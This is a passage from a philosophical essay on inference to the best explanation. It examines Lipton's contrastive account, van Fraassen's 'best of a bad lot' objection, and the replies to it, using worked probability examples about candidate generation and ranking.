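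Good answers to all three challenges would show how people form beliefs, but not that those beliefs are true. Lipton raises the further question of why we should think that we live in the loveliest of all possible worlds, which he calls Voltaire's objection. He doesn't claim to have a full answer, but he responds by appealing to Hume, who argued that no method of reasoning beyond the evidence can be justified without assuming what it is meant to show. If Hume was right, Lipton replies, the success of any other method would be just as mysterious.

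### Does the contrast capture controlled experiments?

Lipton took Semmelweis's research as a model for controlled experiments in general, in which scientists change one thing and keep the rest the same. Aizawa thinks Lipton's analysis works for some of these experiments but not for all.

Aizawa objects that if Semmelweis had believed only that the first ward had a high death rate and the second did not, then for all he knew the second ward's rate was extremely high. It would then have been sensible to try sending the priest and the bell through the second ward, in the hope of reducing its deaths. Semmelweis didn't try this because he knew the second ward's rate was lower. Aizawa concludes that scientists are asking about two things that happened, a high rate in one ward and a low rate in the other, and not about one thing that happened and another that didn't.

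This is a fair point about the form of the question, but it doesn't weaken Lipton's account much. He can change the foil from "not a high rate" to "a low rate", and the reasoning about atmosphere and overcrowding still holds.

The other objection is more serious. In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published experiments on how nerve fibres carry signals. They made the voltage across a nerve fibre's membrane less negative and recorded the electric current that followed. The first current flowed inwards when the fibre was in seawater, but outwards when it was in a solution without sodium. They explained this by proposing that the change in voltage makes the membrane more permeable to sodium. Sodium then flows in from seawater, which contains a lot of it, but flows out of the fibre when there is none outside.

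The direction of the sodium flow differs between the two cases, as Lipton would expect. But the rise in permeability, the more important part of the explanation, is the same in both, so a rule that credits hypotheses only for what differs between the cases would miss it. Aizawa finds the same pattern in an experiment on rats that had learnt their way around a Y-shaped maze. Hungry rats went to the arm with food, and thirsty rats went to the arm with water. Hunger and thirst account for the difference, but the psychologist Edward Tolman also inferred that all the rats had formed a mental map of the maze.

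Lipton could say that the shared factor belongs in the explanation because it helps the difference explain the contrast. A lack of sodium outside the fibre would have no such effect if sodium could not pass through the membrane. This reply is plausible, but it goes beyond the difference condition as he states it.

### One hypothesis at a time

In 1998 the philosopher Frederick Suppe argued that IBE is a bad description of scientific papers, which often don't compare the hypothesis with any rivals. Lipton replied that arguing for a hypothesis by showing its explanatory power "does not require the consideration of alternatives", and that in some cases scientists have no articulated alternative to consider. Even when there are several hypotheses, he said, different scientists may each argue for their own and leave out the others.

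Suppe called this a "surprising move", and it is, because almost everything else Lipton wrote about IBE involves choosing among several candidates. If there is only one live option, the second step has nothing to rank, and the inference depends entirely on whether the explanation is good enough, a condition for which Lipton gives no standard. The reply also fits poorly with the Semmelweis case. Semmelweis's argument for infection was convincing largely because he could show what was wrong with the explanations based on diet, crowding and the priest.

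Aizawa, however, thinks the reply is correct. A scientist may be considering only one hypothesis at a given moment, and its superiority to rivals may emerge over years of work by many people. Hodgkin himself resisted the sodium hypothesis before he accepted it. On this view, the ranking takes place over a field's history, and we shouldn't expect to find it in each paper or each scientist's thinking.

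This is part of Aizawa's broader complaint that Lipton uses one model for three different jobs. Sometimes Lipton describes human psychology, as when he says he wants to know about the mechanism inside the "cognitive black box" that governs inference. In the chapter on Semmelweis he describes how scientists interpret an experiment, and elsewhere he describes how they choose between large theories. The same reasoning might occur in all three, but that needs an argument.

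In the opening chapter of the book, Lipton compares his psychological project with the linguist Noam Chomsky's explanation of how children learn to speak. Children hear too little speech, and too much of it ungrammatical, to work out their language from that alone, so Chomsky concludes that they are born with principles that rule out most possible languages. Lipton thinks that people who draw conclusions from evidence must also rely on principles they can't state, although he doesn't say that these are inborn. Aizawa points out that if children are born assuming that their language has nouns, they never consider a language without nouns or weigh any evidence about it, whereas Hodgkin weighed the evidence and changed his mind. An account that fits the child's case, where most of the possibilities never arise, may not fit Hodgkin's.

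Choosing between theories is the use of IBE least like the example of the walker in the snow. Supporters of rival theories may not accept the same results, and then they have no shared evidence to explain. In that case they can't settle the dispute, as philosophers used to hope, with a crucial experiment whose result one theory explains and its rival doesn't. Lipton suggests that scientists can instead compare how well each theory explains its own data and choose the one that does this better. They are still judging which explanation is best, but the explanations are no longer of the same facts, whereas the person and the monkey are rival explanations of the same tracks.

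## Why can the best available explanation still be improbable?

People can only rank the explanations that somebody has thought of. Bas van Fraassen based the best-known objection to IBE on this fact in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). He called the danger "the best of a bad lot", meaning that the top-ranked explanation may come from a set of candidates that are all false.

### The mouse nobody thought of

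Van Fraassen had already given philosophers a favourite example of IBE in 1980. He hears scratching in the wall and little feet at midnight, his cheese disappears, and he infers that a mouse has moved in. He was making a different point with it, as Lyons (2025) explains in *Believing Existence Abductions*. Scientific realists, who hold that we can have good reason to believe in the unobservable things that scientists describe, argue that anyone who believes in the mouse should believe in protons on similar grounds. Van Fraassen replied that people may only ever believe that the *observable* facts are as their best explanation describes them. A mouse is observable, so the example can't show whether people also believe in the unobservable things their best explanations describe.

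The mouse example becomes a case of a bad lot if nobody in the house has thought of a mouse. Suppose the residents have three candidates: the pipes are knocking, a flatmate is eating the cheese at night, or the house has a ghost. The pipes would explain only the noise in the wall. The ghost would explain anything, which counts against it. The flatmate would explain the missing cheese and, less convincingly, the footsteps. The residents are right to rank the flatmate first, because that is the best of the three explanations, even though the flatmate did not eat the cheese.

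Van Fraassen argues that believing a hypothesis requires at least thinking it more likely to be true than not. The residents have found that the flatmate explains the evidence better than the pipes or the ghost do. To believe the flatmate hypothesis on that basis, they must already think that the truth is more likely to be among their three candidates than outside them, and the comparison gives them no reason to think so. The same problem arises for any method that only ranks the candidates, whether by simplicity, scope or anything else.

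Harman's original premise would have closed the gap, because it also covered explanations that nobody had thought of. *A Defence of Van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), a later paper by van Fraassen and three co-authors, makes the connection fairly explicit. They wrote that even if the best of all possible explanations were always true, someone choosing from a list would still need the premise that no explanation missing from the list is as good as the best one on it. The residents cannot know that this premise is true.

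The same paper corrects a common misreading. The realist philosopher Stathis Psillos had taken van Fraassen to mean that the truth is more likely to lie outside the list than on it, a bold claim that would be hard to support. Ladyman and colleagues answer that van Fraassen wrote only that the lot "may well be" bad, and that defenders of IBE must give reasons for thinking the truth is on the list. This makes van Fraassen's argument easier to defend, but it shows only that the flatmate hypothesis could be improbable, however clearly it beats the pipes and the ghost.

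Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, reports a consensus, shared by IBE's own supporters, against the simple rule that the best available explanation is true. Musgrave, in *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, shows what is wrong with the rule by writing the inference out: a fact obtains, a hypothesis explains it, no available rival explains it as well, and therefore the hypothesis is true. The conclusion follows only if we add that the best available explanation of any fact is true, which is obviously false, and changing "true" to "probably true" doesn't help.

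Musgrave draws the weaker conclusion that it is reasonable to believe the best available explanation tentatively. On his view, the residents were reasonable to suspect the flatmate but turned out to be wrong. That seems fair, and van Fraassen would not call them irrational either, since he objects to believing the best explanation as a *rule*, not to doing so occasionally. They still disagree about the rule, because van Fraassen would ask how it can be reasonable to believe something without a reason to think it more probable than not. Other philosophers have changed the rule. For example, *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations* (Davey 2024) lets people use it only when they have justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations.

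Philosophers mostly discuss the bad lot objection in connection with theories about unobservable things, but Dellsén points out in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* that it applies just as much to conclusions about everyday objects. It also applies when philosophers recommend a theory because it explains more than its current competitors.

### Privilege, force majeure and retrenchment

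Van Fraassen expected defenders of IBE to reply in one of three ways. Some would claim privilege, meaning that people are naturally disposed to hit on the right range of hypotheses. Peirce's guessing instinct, which he attributed to evolution, is one example. Van Fraassen thinks evolution doesn't support this view, because natural selection keeps what has worked and doesn't equip anyone for what comes next. The moths of industrial England grew darker because the light ones were more vulnerable, not because moths had begun to produce more dark offspring. Similarly, our ancestors' survival doesn't make the theories we think of more likely to be true.

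The philosopher Alvin Plantinga suggested that privilege could have a religious basis, because a God who made people in his own image would have equipped them to find the truth. Van Fraassen answers that God might have equipped them to find only the truths that matter to God, such as the difference between love and lust, and left them to guess about quarks.

Van Fraassen's reply to the evolutionary argument is more convincing about quarks than about mice. People have lived with mice for thousands of years and may well be good at suspecting them, and a plumber who has traced hundreds of noises in walls has ordinary evidence about what causes them. But van Fraassen can accept this. He agrees that if you already think the truth is probably among certain alternatives, and you want to choose one, you will choose the one you think best. His complaint is that IBE cannot supply that earlier opinion,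 though experience like the plumber's can.

According to the force majeure argument, we have to choose from the hypotheses we have because there are no others. Van Fraassen replies that circumstances can force us to act on the best alternative but can't force us to believe that it is a good one. He borrows an example from William James, in which a walker in the mountains must either jump a crevasse or spend the night in the open. Either a fall or a night outside would almost certainly kill her. She jumps because even a small chance of getting across is worth taking, so she need not think she is likely to make it. Or suppose that a princess must open one of ten doors, and there are tigers behind nine of them. Her choice shows only that she thought that door had at least a 10 per cent chance of being safe.

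Scientists likewise have to commit their careers to some theory. Van Fraassen observes that a scientist may consider a career worthwhile if it showed where the theory fails, so choosing to work on a theory doesn't show that the scientist believes it is true.

A defender of inference to the best explanation might retrench, claiming only that good explanations are more likely to be true than bad ones, and so the best one we have is likely to be true. Van Fraassen's answer is much bolder than the argument from the bad lot. He says that many theories, perhaps never formulated, explain the evidence at least as well as our best one. They contradict one another, so most of them are false. The only thing we know about our own theory that bears on its truth is that it belongs to this group. He concludes that we should treat it as a random member of the group and think it very improbable.

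David Armstrong took van Fraassen to be "having a bit of fun". Van Fraassen admitted that he thought he knew what was wrong with the argument, but maintained that it stood as a criticism of IBE on its own terms. Ladyman and colleagues later conceded that he "overplays his hand", because he never argues that all those equally good theories exist. They think the mere possibility of equally good rivals makes belief unwarranted. But one could raise a mere possibility against almost any belief, so they also need real examples. They give one from physics, where Bohm's mechanics makes the same predictions as elementary quantum mechanics. The residents of the house face no such rival to their explanation.

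Van Fraassen also considers the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's defence of retrenchment, which holds that if the universe is probably simple, then simple explanations are more likely to be true. Van Fraassen replies that a simple whole can have complicated parts. For example, the living descendants of the medieval writer Geoffrey of Monmouth are easy to pick out if we may mention the past, but someone who had to describe them by their addresses and blood types would see no order in the group.

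### The fastest miler in Britain

Lipton wanted to refute the argument, but he first restated it as the argument from underconsideration, which has two premises. The ranking premise is that scientists always rank a more probable theory above a less probable one, and that if the true theory is on their list, it will probably come first. However, they learn only the order. The no-privilege premise is that scientists have no reason to suppose that their way of producing theories makes a true one likely to be on the list. It follows that the theory they rank first may be true, but they can never have good reason to believe it. Lipton compares this to believing that Jones will win at the Olympics when all you know is that he is the fastest miler in Britain.

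In the comparison, the British race correctly shows that Jones is faster than everyone he ran against. If you also knew his time, you could compare it with the times of Olympic champions and form a sensible opinion of how he ranks against them. To apply Lipton's condition that the best explanation must be "sufficiently good", you need something like a time as well as a finishing order.

A sceptic who argues from underconsideration grants that scientists can rank their theories reliably, which Lipton thinks is more than any sensible realist would claim. The argument is interesting because belief seems to be unjustified even with reliable ranking. Hume's scepticism goes further, since a follower of Hume would not grant that ability.

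People also confuse underconsideration with underdetermination, the problem that the same evidence may support several theories equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Einstein's special relativity and Lorentz's theory of the ether, which make the same predictions. To separate the two problems, Lipton imagines scientists who know every possible theory and all the possible data. They would not face underconsideration, because the true theory would be on their list, but they might still face a tie. The residents have the opposite problem, because the mouse would easily beat the flatmate as an explanation if anyone mentioned it.

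John Stuart Mill expressed both worries in a passage that Lyons quotes. Discussing the theory that light is a wave in an ether, he warned that two conflicting hypotheses sometimes account for the known facts about equally well, and that there are probably a thousand more that "our minds are unfitted to conceive".

Lipton points out that the argument threatens anyone who chooses from a list of theories, whether or not they choose by explanation. He thinks it also threatens van Fraassen's own position, constructive empiricism, because a theory could be missing from the list even if it only has to be right about everything observable, which is all that constructive empiricism says science aims for. Ladyman and colleagues reply that if every theory has many rivals that agree with it about everything observable, an empiricist needs only one of a large number of theories to be on the list, whereas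 a realist needs the true one. That would be a weaker assumption than the realist's, but the empiricist would still have to make it.

### Generation times ranking

Lipton's two premises concern different abilities, and we can assign each a probability. Let g be the probability that the true explanation is among the candidates, and let r be the probability that it ranks first if it is among them. The top-ranked explanation is true only if both happen, so its probability of being true is g × r.

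Suppose that people who investigate mysterious noises have the true explanation on their list 40 per cent of the time, and that when it is there they put it first 95 per cent of the time. Then g × r = 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. In 100 investigations, the truth is on the list in 40 and comes first in 38. The other 62 end in a false conclusion, but only 2 of those are the result of bad ranking. In the remaining 60, no ranking could have helped. Here are the results for some other values:

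| | r = 0.8 | r = 0.95 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| g = 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| g = 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

With perfect ranking, the winner's probability equals g, so g must exceed one half for the winner to be more likely true than not, which is van Fraassen's condition for belief. At g = 0.4, improving r from 0.8 to 0.95 raises the winner's probability by only 0.06, from 0.32 to 0.38. Leaving r at 0.8 and doubling g to 0.8 raises it by 0.32, to 0.64. In general, a small improvement in either ability helps in proportion to the size of the other, so the same small improvement helps more when made to the weaker one. Two fairly good abilities can still leave the winner more likely false than true, since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49.

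Ranking can also be the weaker ability. Van Fraassen imagines a horse race that one of the first six horses will probably win, with horse No. 1 the best of them. Suppose No. 1 has a 25 per cent chance and the other five have 13 per cent each. The winner is then 90 per cent likely to be on the list of six (g), but if it is on the list, the chance that it is No. 1 is only about 28 per cent (r), so g × r is 0.25. If van Fraassen turns away and hears a great cheer at the finish, the best explanation is that No. 1 has won, but he still shouldn't believe it. Gijsbers argues more generally that when several explanations are nearly as good as the best, it may be irrational to choose any of them.

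The formula assumes that at most one candidate is true. As Harman found, rival explanations don't always contradict each other, and the flatmate could be eating some of the cheese while a mouse eats the rest. Then g has to be the probability that at least one candidate is true, and r the probability that a true one wins. The formula allows g and r to be related. Adding candidates can't lower g, but it may lower r, because the true explanation then has more rivals. If going from three candidates to twelve raised g from 0.4 to 0.6 but cut r from 0.95 to 0.6, the result would fall slightly, from 0.38 to 0.36.

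Adding "none of the above", which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis, would make g equal to 1 because the list would be certain to include a truth, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this rarely helps. The hypothesis that special relativity and Lorentz's theory are both false makes no definite predictions, so it will do badly as an explanation, if anyone can rank it at all. In the 100 investigations, "none of the above" would be true in 60 cases but would never be ranked best. So r would fall to 0.38, and the winner would be true as often as before.

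Nobody knows the value of g for science as a whole. In *Explanatory Consolidation*, Dellsén calls the failure to consider serious alternatives "a fact of epistemic life", and Kyle Stanford has argued from historical cases that it happens often. Lipton denies that r could be high while g was low. Jonah Schupbach holds that a form of inference isn't at fault when people apply it to false candidates.

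### When a comparison is not enough

Lipton considers a reply that concedes the argument and settles for comparing theories. If scientists rank theories reliably, each one they adopt is more likely to be true than the one it replaces, so science makes progress towards the truth even if nobody is ever entitled to believe the latest theory.

The burglary example shows how much this would give up. The woman needed only the priors and likelihoods of the two hypotheses to find that a real burglary was forty times more probable than a staged one. To reach her posterior of 0.8, she also needed to know how often homes without a burglary look like hers, which was 1 in 10,000. Suppose that the true figure in her town is 1 in 1,000, because the police often force the wrong doors. Burglary is still forty times more probable than staging, but its posterior falls to about 0.29, so she would be wrong to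 believe that a burglary happened.

Lipton's example of a decision that needs more than a comparison is whether to give a patient a drug with serious side effects. Suppose drug A cures twice as many patients as drug B, and both permanently damage the kidneys of 5 patients in 100. If A cures 60 in 100 and B cures 30, many people with a serious illness would take A. If A cures 2 and B cures 1, A damages the kidneys of more patients than it cures, and a doctor should probably prescribe neither. The comparison between the drugs is the same in both cases, and it would be enough if the doctor had to choose one of them, just as the princess had to open one of the doors. But doctors can usually decline to treat.

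Researchers can also look for a better theory instead of choosing from the list. Lipton notes that they need an absolute judgement to decide when to do that rather than develop the best theory they have. The residents face a similar decision. If the flatmate is 90 per cent likely to be the culprit, they may as well have the awkward conversation, but at 38 per cent they would do better to sit up one night and watch the cheese.

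## Does being good at ranking guarantee good candidates?

Most philosophers who accept the bad lot objection respond by amending the rule. A minority defend it unchanged. On their view, the residents may infer that the flatmate ate the cheese just because no other available explanation is as good. Dellsén calls these defences "reactionary" and examines the three most influential. In two of them, Lipton argues that nobody can be good at ranking explanations without some access to the truth. In the third, Schupbach argues that a bad list doesn't count against the rule.

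### A theory and its negation

Lipton thinks it is hopeless to try to make sure that the truth is on a list by listing every possibility. He points out that two hypotheses are enough if one is the negation of the other. "The flatmate ate the cheese" and "the flatmate did not eat the cheese" are contradictories, meaning that exactly one of them must be true. If there was only one culprit, the flatmate hypothesis and the mouse hypothesis are merely contraries. They can't both be true, but both are false if a rat ate the cheese.

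The probabilities of a hypothesis and its negation add up to 1, so the more probable of the two must have a probability above one half, which is van Fraassen's threshold for belief. The sceptic who argues from underconsideration grants that scientists always rank the more probable of two theories first. So it seems that the residents can ignore the mouse, the rat and everything else they haven't thought of, and just compare the flatmate hypothesis with its negation. Scientists often seem to make this kind of comparison, for instance when they ask whether one thing causes another.

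The sceptic could reply that the concession covered only contraries. Lipton answers that anyone who can rank contraries can rank contradictories too. Let T1 be the hypothesis that the flatmate ate the cheese, and not-T1 its negation. There are two ways to rank them by comparing contraries:

- Find a contrary of T1 that ranks above it. Let T2 be the hypothesis that a mouse ate the cheese. T2 entails not-T1, so not-T1 is at least as probable as T2. If T2 ranks above T1, then so does not-T1.
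- Find a contrary of not-T1 that ranks above it. Let T3 be the hypothesis that the flatmate ate the cheese at two in the morning. T3 entails T1, so T1 is at least as probable as T3. If T3 ranks above not-T1, then so does T1.

For example, if T1 has a probability of 0.3 and T2 has 0.5, then not-T1 has 0.7. If T3 has a probability of 0.6, then T1 has at least 0.6 and not-T1 has at most 0.4.

The logic is fine, but Dellsén argues that it doesn't help IBE, which ranks hypotheses by how well they explain the evidence. His example is a burglary like the one in the woman's house. The hypothesis that someone broke in would explain the broken lock, while the hypothesis that nobody broke in would explain nothing. The break-in therefore automatically ranks higher, as does any potential explanation compared with its own negation. On this method, the residents would have to prefer the hypothesis that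 there is a ghost to the hypothesis that there isn't. The woman would have to conclude both that a burglar broke in and that her husband staged the break-in.

The residents might be able to judge a negation by the specific explanations it covers, but as Dellsén says, they would have to think of those explanations first. "The flatmate did not eat the cheese" is true if a mouse, a rat or a neighbour with a key ate it, and some of these would explain the missing cheese very well. The bad lot objection is that people often can't think of such explanations. Dellsén allows that there may be cases in which a hypothesis and its negation both explain the evidence, but says he cannot think of a plausible one.

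Going through contraries doesn't avoid the difficulty. The comparison with T2 gives a verdict on T1 only when something better than T1 has turned up. Dellsén imagines a detective who worries that her prime suspect is merely the best of a bad lot. If she uses this method successfully, she will find a better suspect and then have the same worry about the new one. The comparison with T3 fails because T3 is just T1 with an extra claim about the time. If the residents can't rank "the flatmate ate the cheese" against its negation, adding "at two in the morning" doesn't help.

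The philosopher Kareem Khalifa argued, less convincingly, that the method would make scientists contradict themselves. Suppose the residents rank the mouse above the flatmate (T1) and the flatmate above the ghost. Because the mouse hypothesis entails not-T1, ranking it above T1 puts not-T1 above T1. Khalifa thought that ranking T1 above the ghost would also put T1 above not-T1, since the ghost hypothesis entails not-T1 too. Dellsén rightly replies that nothing in the method supports this second step. The flatmate can easily be more probable than the ghost without being more probable than all the alternatives put together.

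K. Brad Wray, who defends the argument from underconsideration, objected that the method would support only some consequence of a theory, not the theory "in all its details". Dellsén thinks this misreads Lipton, since T1 can be any theory, however detailed. But Wray's objection does fit what tends to happen when people compare a claim with its negation. Mizrahi's *The Argument from Underconsideration and Relative Realism* adapts an example from Jarrett Leplin in which a man loses power at home, sees workers digging in his yard, and infers that the telephone repairers he called have cut the line. The workers are actually from the cable company. He would have been safer inferring only that some workers had cut the line, which is true. It is easier to show that a modest claim like this is more probable than its negation, but someone who believes only modest claims gives up much of the explanation.

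Lipton also imagines a sceptic who allows scientists to rank contradictories but predicts that the result will usually be disappointing. One member of each pair is normally interesting, like "all planets move in ellipses", and the other boring, like "some planets don't". The sceptic claims that the boring one nearly always deserves to win. Lipton objects that this is a different argument, because the sceptic originally wanted to show that scientists could have no good reason to believe a theory even if it was true, and now claims only that scientists are unlikely to think of interesting truths. Scientists also often rank interesting claims above their boring negations. If they are reliable, those claims are true, and the prediction is wrong.

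The prediction is weaker than the original argument, but it would still give the residents reason to worry. In the hundred investigations of mysterious noises, the true explanation was missing from 60 of the lists. Someone who could correctly rank "it is one of these" against "it is none of these" would choose "none of these" in those 60 cases. We would need evidence about real investigators to know whether they leave out the true explanation this often, because an argument about contradictories can't show that.

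Lipton's argument succeeds against a sceptic who grants that scientists can rank any two claims by probability, whatever method they use. He states the premise in terms of likelihood of truth. But people who rely on IBE have to rank claims by explanatory merit, and they can't rank a hypothesis against its bare negation that way.

### Background beliefs

Lipton's other argument builds on his point that the theories scientists already accept affect how they rank new ones. If most of these background theories were badly wrong, scientists would rank badly. Suppose the residents believe that mice never enter buildings. When a visitor suggests a mouse, they will put it on the list but rank it below the flatmate. And the background theories, as Lipton noted, are themselves the winners of earlier rankings. Dellsén sets out the argument like this:

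1. Scientists are reliable rankers of theories.
2. If scientists are reliable rankers, their background theories are largely or approximately true.
3. If their background theories are largely or approximately true, scientists generally generate approximately true theories.
4. So scientists generally generate approximately true theories.

The sceptic has already granted premise 1. If premises 2 and 3 are also true, the sceptic must give up the claim that scientists have no reason to expect the truth to be on their lists. The background consists of past winners. If g is the probability that scientists list the truth, and r is the probability that they rank it first once it is listed, then each past winner was true with probability g × r. Most of these winners can be expected to be true only if g × r was above one half, which requires g to have been above one half too. So a high r today requires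 a fairly high g in the past.

To support premise 2, Lipton imagines two isolated scientific communities that have always ranked theories equally well. One was lucky enough to think of true theories, while the other thought only of wildly false ones. If both now rank the same new theories, the lucky community will surely do better. So how well people rank depends on how close their accepted theories are to the truth, not just on how carefully they chose them. Lipton concludes that even moderately reliable ranking requires some success in generating true theories. He recognises that this also limits what scientific realists can claim, because perfect ranking would require entirely true background theories, which no science has had.

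Lipton knows that his conclusion sounds odd, because people often recognise a right answer that they had failed to think of. In Plato's *Meno*, a slave boy might never have thought of doubling the area of a square by building a new square on its diagonal, but he can see that this is right when Socrates suggests it. Lipton accepts that scientists sometimes fail in this way. He denies only that they could *always* fail and still be reliable rankers. Even if he is right, his argument concerns the general record of science, so the residents can't use it to work out whether the truth is on their list.

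Psillos defended IBE in a similar way in 1996. He argued that the theories scientists already accept exclude most possible explanations in advance, so a short list of hypotheses can be a good one. Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, describes Psillos's example of the nineteenth-century physicist Augustin Fresnel, who had to choose between two hypotheses about how light waves travel. The wave theory of light had by then replaced the particle theory, so Fresnel could ignore hypotheses about particles. Of the two wave hypotheses, he preferred the one that needed fewer ad hoc adjustments and created fewer new problems.

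Iranzo asks why we should trust the background. Scientists chose the wave theory from an earlier list, which depended on still older theories, and van Fraassen can ask of each list whether the truth was on it. Psillos answers that the evidence for some theories is so strong that they are unlikely to be false. But on his own account, scientists never judge a theory by the evidence alone, because they have always used the background to choose the candidates first. Physics also offers a counterexample. Einstein's proposal that light comes in separate packets, now called quanta, clashed with the wave theory that physicists accepted at the time, so anyone who considered only hypotheses that fitted the background would have left it off the list.

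Psillos admitted that his appeal to background knowledge seems to assume what it should prove, but he thought it was fair to use against van Fraassen, who also needs background beliefs to judge that a theory is right about everything observable. Ladyman and colleagues reply that a follower of van Fraassen needs to assume only that the background theories are right about observable things. Realists assume that these theories are true, and the best-known arguments for this use IBE, the rule in dispute.

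Psillos also accused van Fraassen of a double standard for accepting what Psillos called "horizontal" inferences, to observable things such as mice, while rejecting "vertical" ones, to unobservable things such as electrons. Ladyman and colleagues, who include van Fraassen, answer that the bad lot objection applies to both kinds, and van Fraassen accepts the scepticism that follows. This is consistent, but it makes his position harder to believe, because it means that IBE gives nobody a rule for concluding that there is a mouse in the wall.

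### What does "reliable" mean?

Dellsén has a small objection to premise 3 of Lipton's argument and a larger one to premises 1 and 2. The small objection is that scientists may not have reached their background theories by IBE. Van Fraassen, for example, seems to regard IBE as an invention of philosophers rather than a description of how scientists reason.

The larger objection is that "reliable" has two meanings. It can mean that scientists generally rank the theory with more support from their total evidence first, or that they generally rank the theory closer to the truth first. Dellsén argues that neither meaning makes premises 1 and 2 both plausible. On the first meaning, the sceptic can accept premise 1, but premise 2 is false. Evidence can mislead, so people could weigh it perfectly and still end up with a false background. On the second meaning, premise 2 is plausible, but the sceptic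 has no reason to accept premise 1.

His example is continental drift. Early in the twentieth century, Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents move. The received view was that they had always been roughly where they are now. Dellsén thinks the evidence at the time favoured fixed continents, partly because it indicated that continents couldn't move as fast as Wegener's theory predicted in some important cases. The evidence came to favour drift only in the 1950s or 1960s, partly because of new technology for studying the oceans. So geologists in Wegener's time ranked the two theories correctly given their evidence, even though drift was closer to the truth.

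This case can't show that scientists *usually* rank a false theory above a truer one. Dellsén also goes too far in claiming that scientists could fit their rankings to the truth only by grasping it directly, without evidence. A doctor who follows the evidence will be right about most patients, as long as the evidence seldom misleads. But Lipton's argument depends on what the sceptic has agreed to, and the sceptic has not agreed that scientific evidence seldom misleads. Wray similarly argues in *The Argument from Underconsideration as Grounds for Anti‐realism* (2008) that the inconsistency disappears once we understand what anti-realists mean when they call scientists reliable.

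However, sceptics make their conclusion less surprising by understanding reliability as fit with the evidence. Lipton's statement of their argument assumes that the true theory will probably come first if it is on the list, but Wegener's theory was on the geologists' list and came second. A sceptic who grants only that scientists weigh their evidence well has therefore not granted a high r. This makes the winning theory even less likely to be true. But it is no surprise that people with misleading evidence and incomplete lists may be wrong, whereas it was striking that near-perfect judges could never have good reason to believe their best theory. So Lipton does seem to have shown that scientists can't be excellent at picking out the truth, decade after decade, if their lists hardly ever contain it.

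Iranzo doubts even this, because scientists usually compare only two or three theories. A random guess has a 1 in 2 chance of putting the best of two theories first, and a 1 in 3 chance with three. People with a false background could therefore rank some theories well by luck. Lipton could reply that luck doesn't last, since someone who guesses between two theories 20 times will get 16 or more right less than 1 per cent of the time. Iranzo answers that a long run of success would support only a vague confidence in science as a whole, which he calls "blind realism", since we still wouldn't know which theories to believe. Such a record would also be hard to establish, because counting the successes would require knowing which theories were true.

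Mizrahi gives a more down-to-earth reason for expecting scientists to have good candidates. Wray's version of the no-privilege premise is that scientists are not especially prone to develop true theories. Mizrahi replies that chefs don't need a special gift to make delicious desserts, because they improve with training and practice. Scientists also improve, since they learn from their predecessors' mistakes and have better instruments. The comparison is imperfect because a chef can taste the dessert, whereas scientists can check a theory's predictions but can't separately check its truth. Improvement may also be too small to justify belief. If g rose from 0.1 to 0.4 over a century, the best available theory would still be more likely false than true. Mizrahi himself thinks that science can get closer to the truth, but that we have no good reason to think its best theories are close to it.

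### Is the rule to blame for a bad list?

Schupbach's 2014 defence distinguishes the form of an inference from the material people put into it, and does not depend on how good anyone's list of explanations is. Modus ponens ("if P then Q; P; therefore Q") can lead to a false conclusion when a premise is false, but nobody thinks this is a defect in modus ponens. Schupbach holds that we should judge a form of inference by whether it reliably "preserves good material content". A list of false explanations is bad material, so he concludes that the bad lot objection is no objection to IBE.

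Both Dellsén and Davey complain that Schupbach never explains what preserving good material content means. Dellsén considers two interpretations. On the ordinary one, a good form of inference makes its conclusion probable whenever its premises are true. The premises of IBE are a description of the evidence and the claim that a certain hypothesis explains it better than the other available hypotheses. Dellsén tests IBE against this standard with a version of the mouse case in which the only candidates are an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best explanation of the three, so both premises are true, but the conclusion that someone is playing a prank is very improbable.

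Modus ponens can't fail in this way, because its conclusion is false only if one of its premises is false. Schupbach's comparison treats the listed hypotheses as premises. Dellsén points out that they aren't, and that if they were, the conclusion would already be among them. The second premise only mentions the hypotheses, so "the prank is the best of the three" can be true even if all three are false.

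Dellsén's reply is convincing about modus ponens, but his test is so strict that enumerative induction fails it too. A shopper who infers that every strawberry in the box is ripe, because every strawberry on top is ripe, has a true premise and an improbable conclusion. So Schupbach is partly right that the problem is not special to IBE, although the other inferences that share it are uncertain rather than deductive. Dellsén could accept this, since he takes the bad lot objection to show only that we can't trust IBE in every instance.

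On the other interpretation, we judge IBE by assuming that at least one of the listed hypotheses is true. IBE then does well, but so do some terrible inferences. Suppose a neighbour has blamed nine people in turn for the burglary, the police have cleared all nine, and he now blames a tenth. If we assume that at least one of his ten accusations is true, it has to be the latest, so his nine failures would be part of a good argument for believing him now. Dellsén shows that the same standard would also count some invalid deductive arguments as good. The argument "if there is a ghost, the flatmate is innocent; therefore the flatmate is innocent" is plainly invalid. But if we assume that at least one of "there is a ghost" and "the flatmate is innocent" is true, the premise guarantees the conclusion.

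Davey thinks Dellsén can be answered, but defends a slightly altered rule. Schupbach's argument fails as a defence of the unaltered rule, though he is right that IBE can be a good way to choose from a list that contains the truth. His standard in effect measures r, but the residents need to know g × r before they can believe that the flatmate ate the cheese.

### Rational by whose standards?

Shaffer (2021), in *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality*, argues that van Fraassen confuses two standards of rationality. An ideally rational reasoner knows every possible explanation of the evidence. An epistemically rational reasoner uses IBE just as competently but knows only the explanations that people have formulated. Shaffer states the objection's two premises as the claims that the truth is always more likely to be among the explanations nobody has considered, and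 that, if so, it is irrational to accept the best explanation.

Ideal reasoners have considered every explanation, so the claim about unconsidered explanations is false for them. Shaffer thinks the other premise is false for epistemically rational reasoners, since they can reasonably accept the best explanation anyone has formulated. He concludes that the objection seems to work only if we switch standards partway through.

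This doesn't help the residents. If they think the truth is probably not on their list, they can't also think the flatmate probably ate the cheese, because that hypothesis is on the list and can't be more probable than the list containing the truth. Holding both opinions is inconsistent even by the modest standard for people who haven't thought of everything. Shaffer says the conclusion is rational because it is the most likely of the formulated alternatives. But the sceptic never denied that it is the most likely of them, and that is compatible with a probability of 0.38.

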